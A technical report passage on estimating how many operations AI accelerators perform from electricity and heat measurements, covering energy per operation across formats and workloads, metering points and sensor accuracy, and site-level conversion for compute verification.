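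When a model with 7 billion fp16 parameters generates text for a single user, each new token takes about 14 billion operations. The chip must read 14 GB of parameters to do them, or one byte per operation. The reading uses about 1.5 J, at 105 pJ per byte, and the arithmetic uses 0.01 J, at 0.7 pJ per operation. Including the reading, each operation uses over 100 pJ, roughly 50 to 100 times as much as in a large fp16 matrix multiplication on the same chip.

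Measurements give energies of this size. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) varied the output length on a single A100 and found that each additional token used about 1.72 J. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that would be about 120 pJ per operation. The study also concludes that reading the prompt uses negligible energy, but its support for this is weak. Its fitted line gives −6.5 J at zero output tokens, although energy use cannot be negative, and the prompt would account for a larger share of the energy when prompts are long and answers are short.

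Papers disagree on whether a chip draws less power during writing than during prompt reading. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the power as lower during writing. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that average power is essentially the same in both phases, because memory traffic takes a large share of the chip's power. Its tests used a laptop GPU and a small embedded one, so the result may not carry over to data center accelerators. Either way, power falls much less than the operation rate. The laptop GPU can do about 79 fp32 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, and writing tokens needs less than a tenth as many operations per byte loaded.

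Operators can narrow the gap by answering many users at once. With 64 requests in a batch, the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, and the memory energy in the example drops to about 1.6 pJ per operation. Batching does not reduce the energy of reading the intermediate results that the model stores for each conversation, because the chip must read those separately. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) models each request as a number of matrix operations plus a number of bits moved to or from memory, and lists prompt length, batching and reuse of stored results among the factors that change the total.

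A verifier therefore needs to know the workload as well as the model and the chip. If an operator claims to be answering single requests but is training instead, the energy reading may look reasonable even though the operator is performing 50 times as many operations as it declared.

The energy per operation also varies in compute-bound work, because a real network does more than multiply matrices. Kimpson and colleagues compared int8 zeros with language-model blocks from one layer of the open model Pythia-6.9B, with its matrix multiplications converted to int8. On real text, each additional operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another, compared with 0.53 pJ for the zeros. Operand values might explain a factor of two or three. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the parts of the layer that stayed in fp16, from rescaling numbers between formats, and from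 extra memory traffic.

Both figures are higher than the 2.19 pJ measured for the most energy-intensive fp16 matrix multiplication in the 60-way experiment, even though the 2.19 pJ includes overhead and they do not. An "int8 workload" can therefore use more energy per operation than an fp16 one. Older software can also raise the average energy per operation by running more slowly. On GPUs of the H100's generation, *The Tensor-Core Beamformer* found that programs reach full speed in the matrix circuits only if they use a newer set of instructions.

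### Chips of the same model

Two chips of the same model can use different amounts of energy for identical work, because manufacturing leaves small differences in their transistors. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their key measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%. On Perlmutter, Bhalachandra and colleagues saw less than 2% variation in power across three machines. Gregersen and colleagues occasionally saw shifts of up to 10 W when their cloud provider moved them to another GPU.

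Larger samples show a wider spread. For *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), Sinha, Guliani and colleagues collected more than 18,800 hours of data from five large computing clusters, including Summit, with over 27,000 NVIDIA V100s, and Corona, with 328 AMD MI60s. The time for the same fp32 matrix multiplication varied between GPUs by 7–9% on four of the clusters and by 5% on the fifth. These ranges exclude outliers, the worst of which took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

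The differences in speed largely reflect differences in energy per operation. Sinha and colleagues compared two V100s at opposite extremes of one cluster. Both averaged 44°C and drew close to their 300 W limit, but one reached the limit at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz. The slower chip took 8% longer to do the same multiplication, so it used about 8% more energy. Water cooling kept temperatures within a narrower range than air cooling but did not reduce the variation in speed.

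Some GPUs on Summit ran at normal speed while reporting as little as 255 W. If those readings are accurate, the GPUs used about 15% less energy than their neighbors. But the readings came from the GPUs' own sensors, so a faulty sensor could also explain them.

The spread in speed was wider, at 22%, when the GPUs trained an image-recognition network, but it is weaker evidence of differences in energy per operation because most of those GPUs ran at their maximum clock, well below the power limit, and the slower ones tended to draw less power.

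Differences between chips are easier for a verifier to deal with than the other causes. They are fairly stable over time. Repeated runs on the same GPU typically varied by less than 0.5% on Summit and on Longhorn, another V100 cluster, though by 6% on Corona. The differences also tend to average out over thousands of chips, provided the verifier calibrates on a random sample. If the operator picks the sample, it can choose unusually inefficient chips and make the energy per operation look higher than it is.

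### Generations and makers

Newer accelerators usually do more operations per joule, though the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Dividing the published fp16 peak by the power rating gives 0.78 trillion operations per joule for the A100 and 1.41 trillion for the H100, which is 1.8 times as many. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) lists the H200, which has the same architecture as the H100, at the same 700 W.

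Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, compared the B200 with the previous-generation H200 on real training jobs. The B200 trained an image network 1.85 times as fast and a small language model 1.55 times as fast, with 32% better energy efficiency. A verifier who applied an H200 calibration to B200s doing this kind of work would therefore undercount the operations by about a quarter.

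A chip's generation does not reliably predict its efficiency. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) compared the RTX 5080, a Blackwell chip for home computers, with a chip from the H100's generation. The newer chip did fewer operations per joule in most of the fp8 matrix tests. The study attributes at least part of this to immature software, so the same chip might become more efficient as its software improves.

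Published figures for operations per joule rise quickly with formats shorter than 16 bits. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak fp8 speed as twice its peak fp16 speed, or about 2.8 trillion operations per joule at 700 W, and Blackwell adds fp4 at twice the fp8 rate. These figures are calculated from specifications, not measured, and they assume that the chip can hold its peak speed within its power rating. However, the B200 had to slow down when Liu and colleagues ran fp8 multiplications on it.

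Structured sparsity makes operations harder to count. The developer sets two out of every four parameters to zero in a fixed pattern, and the chip skips the multiplications by those zeros. NVIDIA's peak figures for sparse operations are double the dense ones because they include the skipped multiplications, so the chip carries out only half the advertised number. In the A100 experiment, by contrast, the chip multiplied the zeros like any other number.

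The declared number format may not be enough to determine a chip's energy per operation. Tenstorrent's Grayskull, an accelerator that keeps data close to its processing units to save energy, lets the user trade accuracy for speed within a single format. *Assessing Tenstorrent's RISC-V MatMul Acceleration Capabilities* (2025) measured up to 1.56 trillion bf16 operations per joule on this chip. It was more energy-efficient than an A100 at reduced accuracy, but not in general at its most accurate setting.

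Bhalachandra and colleagues cite 19 pJ per fp64 operation for the whole of Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD accelerators. The A100 they tested used 21.4 pJ per fp64 operation with random data, not counting the rest of the machine.

### Sizes of the causes and what would reveal them

The sizes below come from different chips and tests, and some overlap, so multiplying them all together would overstate the range.

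| Cause | Size | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5× from fp32 to int8 on an A100, including the change of circuits; 1.4× from fp16 to int8 | Running the declared program again; trustworthy counters for each type of circuit |
| Operand values | 1.7–1.9× on an A100, with overhead included | Running the work again with the original data |
| Distance the data travels | 1.04× between cache and main memory for large matrices; 5.5% from a better kernel on a B200 | The kernel's code; counters of memory traffic |
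| Clock and voltage | About 1.5×, assumed | The clock frequency, together with the chip's voltage table |
| Type of work | 5–6× between int8 zeros and a real network layer; 50–100× between large matrix products and single-user text generation, by calculation | The program, batch size and token counts, checked by running it again |
| Individual chip | 2–3% among a few A100s; 5–9% within large clusters, with some outliers | Calibrating every chip, or a random sample chosen by the verifier |
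| Generation and maker | 1.8× from A100 to H100 in fp16, from specifications; 1.3× from H200 to B200, measured in training | Inspecting the hardware |

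## Measuring electricity at the chip and the server

To estimate operations from energy use, a verifier needs an energy reading, which depends on where the meter is. A meter farther from the chip covers more equipment, so the same computation gives a higher reading at the rack than at the chip.

### Metering points between the rack and the chip

A power distribution unit, in effect a heavy-duty power strip, supplies alternating current to the servers in a rack. Each server's power supplies convert it to direct current, at 12 V for GPUs on ordinary plug-in cards. Voltage regulators on the accelerator's board then lower the voltage to about 1 V for the chip.

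Many racks already have a meter in the power distribution unit. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, used one to record the power of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They took a reading once a minute and did not report the meter's accuracy. Distribution units can also feed other equipment. The units in this rack also powered a water-cooled door, although the door and the server were on separate units.

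A meter at a server's inlet measures the power drawn by the whole server, including losses in its power supplies. Commercial meters typically take 1 to 10 readings a second. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that reports total power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) recorded this total once a second on a server with two Blackwell GPUs, alongside separate figures for the GPUs, processors and memory. Those figures leave out part of the total, including power used by the fans, drives and baseboard, and losses in the power supplies and voltage regulators. The controller belongs to the operator, so its readings are as hard to trust as the chip's own.

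The next place to measure is between the power supply and the rest of the machine. ESAIL, an energy-efficiency lab at Heidelberg University, routes all the power cables of a desktop computer through a measuring board about the size of a motherboard. The board measures the power used by the processor, the GPU and the motherboard separately, taking more than 400 readings a second with an accuracy of about 3%. It takes standard PC connectors, so an eight-GPU server would probably need a different design.

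Sensors can also go on the supply lines of a single accelerator board. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open design that takes 20,000 readings a second and whose components cost less than €100. Its worst-case error is 4.2 W (3.5% of full load) on a 12 V line carrying up to 10 A, and 5.0 W (2.1%) on one carrying up to 20 A. Someone has to open the server to install it. A plug-in card draws up to 75 W through its slot and the rest through cables, so the installer also has to fit a modified slot adapter.

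The last measurement point is the sensor built into the accelerator board. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) took several NVIDIA cards apart and found that the current passes through the sensor before it reaches the voltage regulators. The reading therefore includes the regulators' losses, and it also includes the power used by the board's memory.

AMD's sensors may not all cover the same parts. ESAIL found that the sensor on one AMD consumer card read about 20 W below the external meter. The energy gap was 11.7% when training one image network and 15.9% when training another that used memory more heavily. ESAIL attributes the gap to the sensor tracking the chip and omitting regulator losses. On a different AMD card, van der Vlugt and colleagues found that the built-in readings closely matched their own measurements.

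| Metering point | What the reading covers | Accuracy | Readings | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack distribution unit | The server, and anything else on the same unit | Not given at Brookhaven | One a minute at Brookhaven | Often already there |
| Server inlet | The whole server, with power supply losses and fans | Depends on the meter | 1–10 a second | A meter on every power cable |
| Between power supply and system | Everything after the power supply, split by component | About 3% | Over 400 a second | Rerouting all the power cables |
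| Board supply lines | One accelerator board, with its memory and regulators | 4–5 W per 12 V line | 20,000 a second | Opening the server and adapting the slot |
| Built-in sensor | Usually the whole board | About 5% on NVIDIA cards | 10 a second on most recent NVIDIA cards | None, but the operator controls it |

External meters are more accurate than built-in sensors but difficult to extend to large clusters because they need dedicated equipment, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). For verification between states, Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to design or identify suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. The enclosures matter because an operator could otherwise power extra chips through a second cable that bypasses the meter.

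### How a meter senses current

Power is voltage multiplied by current. A meter can read voltage directly with an analog-to-digital converter, but it has to convert current into a voltage first.

The simplest way to measure current is with a shunt, a resistor with a small, known resistance placed in the current's path. The voltage across it is proportional to the current. One NVIDIA card that Yang and colleagues took apart has shunts of 0.005 ohms, so a current of 10 A through one produces 0.05 V and wastes half a watt. If the true resistance is 3% below the nominal value, every reading is 3% too low.

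Shunts are also easy to tamper with. Yang and colleagues mention hobbyists who short-circuit the shunts on their graphics cards so that the cards draw more power than their limits allow. An operator could presumably do the same to make a built-in sensor read low.

A Hall-effect sensor measures the magnetic field around a conductor. It works with steady current and needs no electrical contact, so it can be built into a clamp that fits around a cable. Yang and colleagues describe clamp meters as less accurate than shunts. Hall sensors can pick up stray magnetic fields and may show a small current when none is flowing. PowerSensor3 uses a differential type that responds very little to outside fields, and its users correct that zero error by averaging about 128,000 readings with no load attached.

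A Rogowski coil is a loop of wound wire that closes around a cable. It produces a voltage only while the current is changing. If a board draws a steady 25 A at 12 V, it uses 300 W, but the coil's output is zero. If the current then rises to 30 A, the coil produces a pulse from which the meter can calculate the 5 A rise, but not the 25 A starting level. A coil can therefore be used to measure total energy on the alternating-current side, where mains current changes constantly, but not on the direct-current side.

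All of these sensors need a voltage reading to measure power. Van der Vlugt and colleagues warn that the supply voltage may shift under load and that each cable's voltage must be measured separately. If a 12 V line sags by 5% while carrying 30 A, the board receives 342 W, but a meter that assumes 12 V reports 360 W. An operator could make such a meter under-report power by raising the voltage slightly, which would deliver more power at the same current. With alternating current, the meter also has to multiply current and voltage many times within each mains cycle, because the two can be out of step.

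### Sampling rate and aliasing

A chip's power can change within milliseconds (ms), so a meter that takes occasional readings can give a misleading average. Suppose a chip draws 400 W for 25 ms, then 100 W for 75 ms, and repeats this pattern. Its average power is 175 W. A meter that takes one reading every 100 ms always samples the same point in the pattern, so it reports either 400 W or 100 W, depending on when it started.

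If the meter takes a reading every 101 ms instead, each reading falls 1 ms later in the pattern than the one before. The readings take about 10 seconds to go through a full cycle, so the power appears to rise and fall slowly even though the pattern repeats ten times a second, an effect called aliasing. To follow a repeating pattern, a meter needs more than two readings per repetition, and more still if the pattern has sharp edges.

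A meter can measure total energy without following the pattern, as long as it averages power with no gaps between readings. A meter that reports the true average power for each minute gives the correct energy for the hour, while one that takes a single instantaneous reading each minute may not. Capacitors on the accelerator board help slightly by smoothing the current that an external meter measures. They store energy only briefly, so they barely affect the total.

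### NVIDIA's built-in sensor

Yang and colleagues tested the built-in power sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 chip generations. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power in a regular pattern, then compared the reported power with that pattern. For the GPUs they could physically reach, they also used an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second.

They first measured how often the reported value changed, which was about every 100 ms on the A100 and every 20 ms on the V100. Next, they set the pattern to repeat every 100 ms. Readings averaged over the full 100 ms should then have stayed flat, and on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, they did. On the A100 the readings rose and fell, which meant that each value covered only part of the interval.

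To find the length of that part, Yang and colleagues calculated what the sensor would have reported with different averaging windows and compared the results with the real readings. The best match for the A100 was a 25 ms window, which means its sensor measures power for only a quarter of the running time. The V100's sensor averages over 10 ms of every 20, so it covers half.

The resulting errors are large for short programs. In one test, the A100 sensor reported anything from 80 W to 200 W for the same program, which ran for about a third of a second. Yang and colleagues also ran nine programs closer to real workloads, including matrix multiplication and the training and use of neural networks, on an RTX 3090 and an A100. When they ran each program once and used the sensor's readings without correction, the energy estimate was wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%.

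Their correction has several steps:

- Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least 5 seconds.
- On chips with gaps in their sampling, add eight short pauses, evenly spaced among the repetitions, so that the 25 ms window falls on different parts of the program.
- Repeat the whole test four times, with a random delay before each.
- Discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest back in time to line up with the work they describe.

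This correction reduced the average error to 4.9%. The remaining error closely matched each card's error under a constant load (−5.4% for the A100), so the correction had removed almost all of the timing error.

This method requires control over when the program runs, so a verifier cannot use it on an operator's own jobs. But the gaps matter less for a job lasting weeks, because the sampled windows fall on many different parts of the work. They remain a problem if the work repeats in step with the sensor, or if an operator schedules work in the gaps. Such scheduling would be difficult, because Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to control or synchronize with the sensor's timing.

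### Newer chips, drivers and the energy counter

Since 2023, new versions of NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU, have let users choose between an "instant" power reading and an average over one second. The A100 still averaged only 25 ms out of every 100 under every driver that Yang and colleagues tested. The H100's instant reading also covers only 25 ms out of every 100.

The GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with a processor, was worse. Its window covered 20 ms of GPU activity and 10 ms of processor activity in every 100 ms. The "instant" GPU reading also included the processor's power. Yang and colleagues' tests end with this generation, so they do not show whether Blackwell chips have the same gaps.

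Many recent studies replace the power reading with a separate counter that adds up the energy the GPU has consumed. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter because a one-second average cannot resolve short stretches of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found the counter on data center GPUs and Blackwell server cards, but not on workstation cards of the A100's generation.

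This counter's accuracy is unclear. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* describes it as exact for its purpose. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) assumes it has the same gaps as the power reading and takes precautions against them. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter and does not document whether it shares the gaps. They measured energy by repeating identical matrix multiplications, so any gaps should make little difference to their results.

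Kimpson and colleagues adopted a tolerance of ±5%, which NVIDIA documents only for the power readings of its Fermi and Kepler chips from the early 2010s. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) also relies on ±5%. Tests of newer cards give the figure some support. NVIDIA's manual gave ±5 W for the power reading, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the load and was within ±5% (±35 W on a 700 W chip) on most of the cards they tested.

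Some of the apparent error in that test may have come from the external meter. Its current readings were rated to within 0.5 A, or 4% of the 12.5 A that flows through a 12 V cable carrying 150 W. It also missed up to 10 W that reaches the card through a separate 3.3 V line, so an accurate sensor could have appeared to read high.

Power readings on AMD's data center chips also differ in how quickly they respond. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) found that the average power reported by the MI250X and MI300A took a few seconds to follow a jump from idle to full load. The energy counter updated every few milliseconds, so dividing the change in energy by the time between updates gave a much faster power reading.

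### The overhead of a single chip

Even a perfect meter does not separate the energy used for computation from overhead. An idle chip's power draw varies, so there is no single baseline to subtract from the total.

Kimpson and colleagues took five readings of an idle A100's power draw in each of five situations: before any program had opened a connection to the GPU, after one had, after it had also loaded data into memory, immediately after heavy computation, and after a 60-second rest. The lowest reading was 62.9 W, before any program had connected. The highest was 96.2 W, right after heavy computation, and the draw fell to 76.5 W over the next four readings. Part of the extra draw after computation is probably leakage, which rises with temperature.

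The readings span 33.3 W. A meter error of 5% either way widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, so the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 W. A better meter could remove at most 7.9 W of that uncertainty. Using the typical reading for each state would narrow the spread to 23.9 W, but Kimpson and colleagues kept the extremes because an operator could leave a chip in any of these states, and a power meter does not show which.

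The choice of baseline matters most when the chip is doing little work. In the table below, computation uses 0.77 pJ per operation, the marginal energy measured for fp16 products of zeros.

| Total power | Operations per second if the overhead is 62.9 W | Operations per second if the overhead is 96.2 W |
|---|---|---|
| 300 W | 308 trillion | 265 trillion |
| 200 W | 178 trillion | 135 trillion |
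| 110 W | 61 trillion | 18 trillion |

At 300 W the two estimates differ by 16%, but at 110 W one is more than three times the other.

A fixed baseline also lets the operator hide computation. If the verifier always subtracts 96 W and the true overhead is 75 W, the operator can use 21 W for computation that the verifier will count as overhead. At 0.53 pJ per operation, that is enough for about 40 trillion int8 operations a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treat overhead as a range rather than subtracting a single figure.

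Researchers who control the machine can reduce the error from a drifting power baseline by taking their measurements close together. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* subtracts a baseline of 76.7 W from its A100 readings, but because that baseline drifts, it runs the programs being compared back to back in one session.

### The rest of the server

A server adds overhead to the power its chips draw. Latif and colleagues tested a server rated at 10.2 kW, but it never drew more than about 8.5 kW, even when they stress-tested the GPUs and processors together. The table gives its median power. "GPUs busy" is the utilization that the monitoring software reported, and it does not show how close the chips were to their peak throughput.

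| Work | Median power | GPUs busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 kW | – |
| Training an image network, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 36% |
| Training the same network, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 77% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model on questions about images | 7.92 kW | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 100% |
| GPU and processor stress test | 8.43 kW | 100% |

According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025), many estimates of AI's electricity use multiply rated power by running time. For this server, that method would overstate the energy of the language-model run by 29% and give more than twice the actual energy of the first image run.

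Latif and colleagues did not meter the components separately, but the GPUs' power ratings give a rough upper limit on the GPUs' share. Eight H100s at their full 700 W would draw 5.6 kW. During language-model training, at least 2.3 kW, or 29% of the total, therefore went to CPUs, memory, fans, network equipment and conversion losses. That share was probably larger, because the GPUs are unlikely to have run at full power throughout.

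The power drawn by parts other than the GPUs also varies. The processor stress test added 460 W, more than the full rating of an A100, and a meter at the inlet could not distinguish it from extra GPU work. Latif and colleagues note that liquid cooling could allow the same computation with less fan power, which would lower the server's reading and move some of the cooling energy elsewhere in the building.

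The two image-network runs show that server energy can be a poor measure of computation. Both trained the same network on the same images for 200 passes, so they needed essentially the same number of model operations. The small-batch run took 26 hours and used 123 kWh, while the large-batch run took 5 hours and used 30 kWh. Subtracting the energy the server would have used idling for the same time leaves about 73 and 20 kWh, which still differ by a factor of 3.6.

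A fixed ratio between GPU power and server power does not work well either. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) predicted a whole system's energy use from the GPUs' own readings for 12 language models, with average errors ranging from 28.5% to 44.2%. A verifier with an inlet meter would have to estimate the GPUs' energy use from the whole system's, and has no reason to expect smaller errors.

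### Random error and calibration error

Random error differs from one reading to the next and is as likely to be high as low, so it shrinks with averaging and is negligible over a week. When van der Vlugt and colleagues measured a small, steady load at 20,000 readings a second, individual readings scattered by about 0.72 W. Averaging them in groups of 40 reduced the scatter to 0.11 W. This matches the expected reduction, since random error falls with the square root of the number of readings averaged, and the square root of 40 is about 6.3.

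Calibration error is the same in every reading, so measuring for longer does not reduce it. A chip that averages 300 W uses 50 kWh in a week, and a meter that reads 5% low misses 2.5 kWh of that. At 0.77 pJ per operation, 2.5 kWh is enough for 1.2×10^19 fp16 operations, or about 6% of what an A100 could do in that week at its peak.

Adding up readings from many meters can reduce the percentage error, an advantage that a single meter on a rack lacks. If 100 sensors have independent errors of about 5%, the error in their total is about 0.5%. Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors by model or manufacturer, which suggests that the errors are at least partly independent, but they caution that the errors may not average out.

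Calibrating a meter against a more accurate one can remove most of its error. Yang and colleagues found that the readings of an RTX 3090's built-in sensor were almost perfectly linear against those of an external meter, with a slope slightly different from one. Correcting for each card's slope and offset would bring the sensor's energy error close to zero relative to the external meter. The correction stays accurate only if the meter is stable. PowerSensor3's average readings, for example, moved by no more than 0.09 W over 50 hours on a load of about 90 W.

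A verifier can also avoid the problem by using the same meter for calibration and later readings. If the meter reads 5% low, the overhead and the energy per operation measured on the operator's machine are also 5% low, and the error cancels when the verifier converts later readings into operations. This requires the operator to run known work on the metered machine. If the verifier calibrates on its own hardware with a second meter, the calibration errors of both meters affect the result.

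## Reading a data center's electricity and heat

An electricity meter at a data center's grid connection covers thousands of accelerators and can be installed without opening a server. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole site, while metering every chip precisely may require redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors. But a site meter also counts the energy used by other processors, network switches and cooling. The verifier has to estimate that energy and subtract it, which introduces error.

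### From the utility meter to operations

The whole conversion fits in one formula:

operations = (E / PUE × s − E₀) / r

- E is the energy the site used over the period, in joules.
- PUE is power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment used. IT equipment means servers, storage and network gear.
- s is the accelerators' share of the IT energy.
- E₀ is the accelerators' overhead energy.
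- r is the marginal energy per operation.

E can exceed the grid meter reading because some data centers generate part of their own power. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization Epoch AI tracks data centers, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has natural gas turbines as well as substations. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

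A verifier with access to the building can place meters closer to the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. Grid power enters through 60 main switchboards of about 3 MW each and ends at panels of up to 197.5 kW, each enough for about four GPU racks. A meter on one of those panels would leave out the building's cooling and any racks on other panels.

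Meta also has readings from the power supplies in each rack, but these were consistently too high when engineers checked them against an oscilloscope and the panel sensors. Ardestani and colleagues suspect the manufacturer biases the readings upward for safety. They correct for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum.

### Power usage effectiveness

A PUE of 1.2 means that for every joule the IT equipment uses, the site uses another 0.2 J for cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives the measured PUE of each of the company's large sites. The average over the latest twelve months was 1.09, and individual sites ranged from 1.04 to 1.15. Google compares this with an industry average of 1.56. A verifier who applied the industry average to a site with a PUE of 1.09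 would underestimate its IT energy by 30%.

PUE also changes with the weather. At Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, it rose from 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.22 in the third. Using the winter figure in summer would overstate the IT energy by 12%. Separate meters for the cooling equipment would remove this error.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy divided by its IT energy, and the IT energy includes the fans inside servers, even though they do cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated switch from air cooling to warm-water cooling that lowered annual PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and the site's total energy by 37.9%. If the computing load was the same in both cases, IT energy must have fallen by about 29%, presumably in large part because the servers needed less fan power. A verifier who corrected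 only for the change in PUE would mistake that reduction for a drop in computation.

Temperature also affects the servers directly. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) draws on measurements of a liquid-cooled GPU server that ran a training job with coolant entering at 24, 39 and 47°C. The server's power rose by about 0.28% per degree, so coolant 10°C warmer adds nearly 3% to the reading. Heat can also slow the chips down. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

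### The accelerators' share

In Meta's planning figures, GPUs get about 51% of a site's IT power. The IT budget is 162 MW, or 2.7 MW per main switchboard. GPU racks get 118 MW of this, and the GPUs get about 70% of the racks' power. The rest of the IT budget goes to processors and switches in the racks, the network that connects the racks, storage and other support services, equipment that cools the racks' liquid, and a reserve. Epoch AI assumes 1.74 W of IT power for each watt of chip power, based on the specifications of a GB200 server, which gives the chips a 57% share.

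These shares apply at full load and fall when the chips slow down. Meta's plan allows about 1.9 kW of IT power for each GPU, including 960 W (51%) for the GPU itself. If the GPU dropped to 480 W and everything else stayed the same, its share would fall to 34%, but a verifier still using 51% would estimate its power at over 700 W. In practice the share would probably fall less, since fans and processors also use less power when there is less to do. Subtracting the other equipment's power in watts would be safer, but the verifier would then have to measure it.

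### A worked example

Suppose a site with 60,000 A100s draws an average of 30 MW for a week, using 5.04 GWh. The best measurements of overhead and energy per operation are for the A100, but the site-level ratios below come from Meta's newer hardware, so the example is only illustrative.

- **IT energy.** Meta plans 0.3 MW of cooling and other mechanical power for every 2.7 MW of IT power, a ratio equivalent to a PUE of 1.11. Dividing by this leaves 4.54 GWh.
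- **Accelerator energy.** At a share of 51%, the A100s used 2.32 GWh, an average of 230 W each.
- **Energy above overhead.** At 80 W per chip, overhead takes 0.81 GWh. This leaves 1.51 GWh, or 5.4×10^12 J.
- **Operations.** At the 2.54 pJ per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for language-model blocks, the site carried out 2.1×10^24 operations.

The table shows how much the result changes when one value at a time varies over a plausible range. The PUE range runs from Google's most efficient site to Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies. The last two rows use A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues.

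| Link in the chain | Value used | Range | Highest count divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.11 | 1.04–1.20 | 1.25 |
| Accelerators' share | 51% | 51–57% | 1.18 |
| Overhead per chip | 80 W | 63–96 W | 1.25 |
| Energy per operation | 2.54 pJ | 0.53–3.21 pJ | 6.1 |

Energy per operation adds by far the most error. Its uncertainty alone gives a range from 1.7×10^24 operations to 1.0×10^25, the EU's threshold. The other three links together change the count by a factor of 1.8 at most, so even a perfect meter on every chip would leave most of the uncertainty. The true range is wider, because chips generating text for one user at a time can use over 100 pJ per operation. In that case, the site would have done about 5×10^22 operations or fewer.

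The energy per operation is less uncertain if the operator cooperates. The 0.53 pJ figure comes from multiplying matrices of zeros, which an honest operator has no reason to do. If the verifier knows that the chips are running language-model layers like those in the calibration, the range narrows to 2.54–3.21 pJ, a factor of 1.3. PUE and overhead then matter about as much as the energy per operation, so metering closer to the chips becomes worthwhile.

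### Heat as a second reading

Almost all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat inside it. A chip's results store practically no energy, and very little leaves the building as light or sound. The cooling system therefore carries away nearly the same energy that the electricity meters recorded. If liquid carries the heat, the amount is:

heat per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

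The mass flow is the number of kilograms of coolant that pass each second. The specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin (K), which is the same size as one degree Celsius, and is about 4,186 J for water. If a megawatt of heat warms the water by 10 K, the flow must be 1,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 24 kg/s.

A verifier can measure the heat carried away by the coolant with a flow meter and two thermometers, one where the coolant enters and one where it leaves. Suppose each thermometer has an error of 0.1 K and the flow meter has an error of 1%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a temperature rise of 10 K is uncertain by 0.14 K, or 1.4%. Including the flow error raises the uncertainty in the heat to 1.7%. The operator can increase this error by running the pumps faster. At twice the flow, the same heat warms the water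 by only 5 K, and the error rises to 3.0%. The verifier also has to know what the coolant is, because antifreeze lowers its specific heat.

Heat is useful mainly as a check on the electricity meters. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing metered power with heat emissions and with the cooling and electrical equipment on site. Chips powered through a hidden cable still warm the coolant, so an operator would have to hide their heat as well as their electricity use.

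A coolant reading can also include less equipment than an electricity meter on the same rack. In Meta's racks, liquid cools the GPUs, the processors and the switches that link the GPUs, while air cools the drives and some of the network cards. This helps only modestly in isolating the GPUs' power use, because they account for at most 73% of the planned power of the liquid-cooled parts.

Even a perfect heat measurement adds no information about the number of operations per joule, because a joule warms the water by the same amount whether it went into an int8 multiplication, a memory read or leakage. In the worked example, such a measurement would confirm the 5.04 GWh but leave the sixfold range in energy per operation unchanged.

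### Thermal lag

Changes in a chip's power appear late and smoothed out in the coolant temperature readings. Heat passes from the chip into a cold plate (a metal block with channels for liquid), then into the coolant, which carries it through the pipes. Each stage has to warm up before it passes on more heat.

How quickly a cooling stage passes on a change in heat depends on its time constant, which is its heat capacity multiplied by its thermal resistance to the next stage. Suppose a cold plate contains half a kilogram of copper, which takes about 190 J to warm by 1 K, and is 0.03 K warmer than the coolant for every watt that flows through it. Its time constant is about 6 seconds, so six seconds after a jump in the chip's power, the heat flow into the coolant has completed about 63% of its rise. If the power rises and falls once a second, the swing in heat flow that reaches the coolant is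 only about 3% as large.

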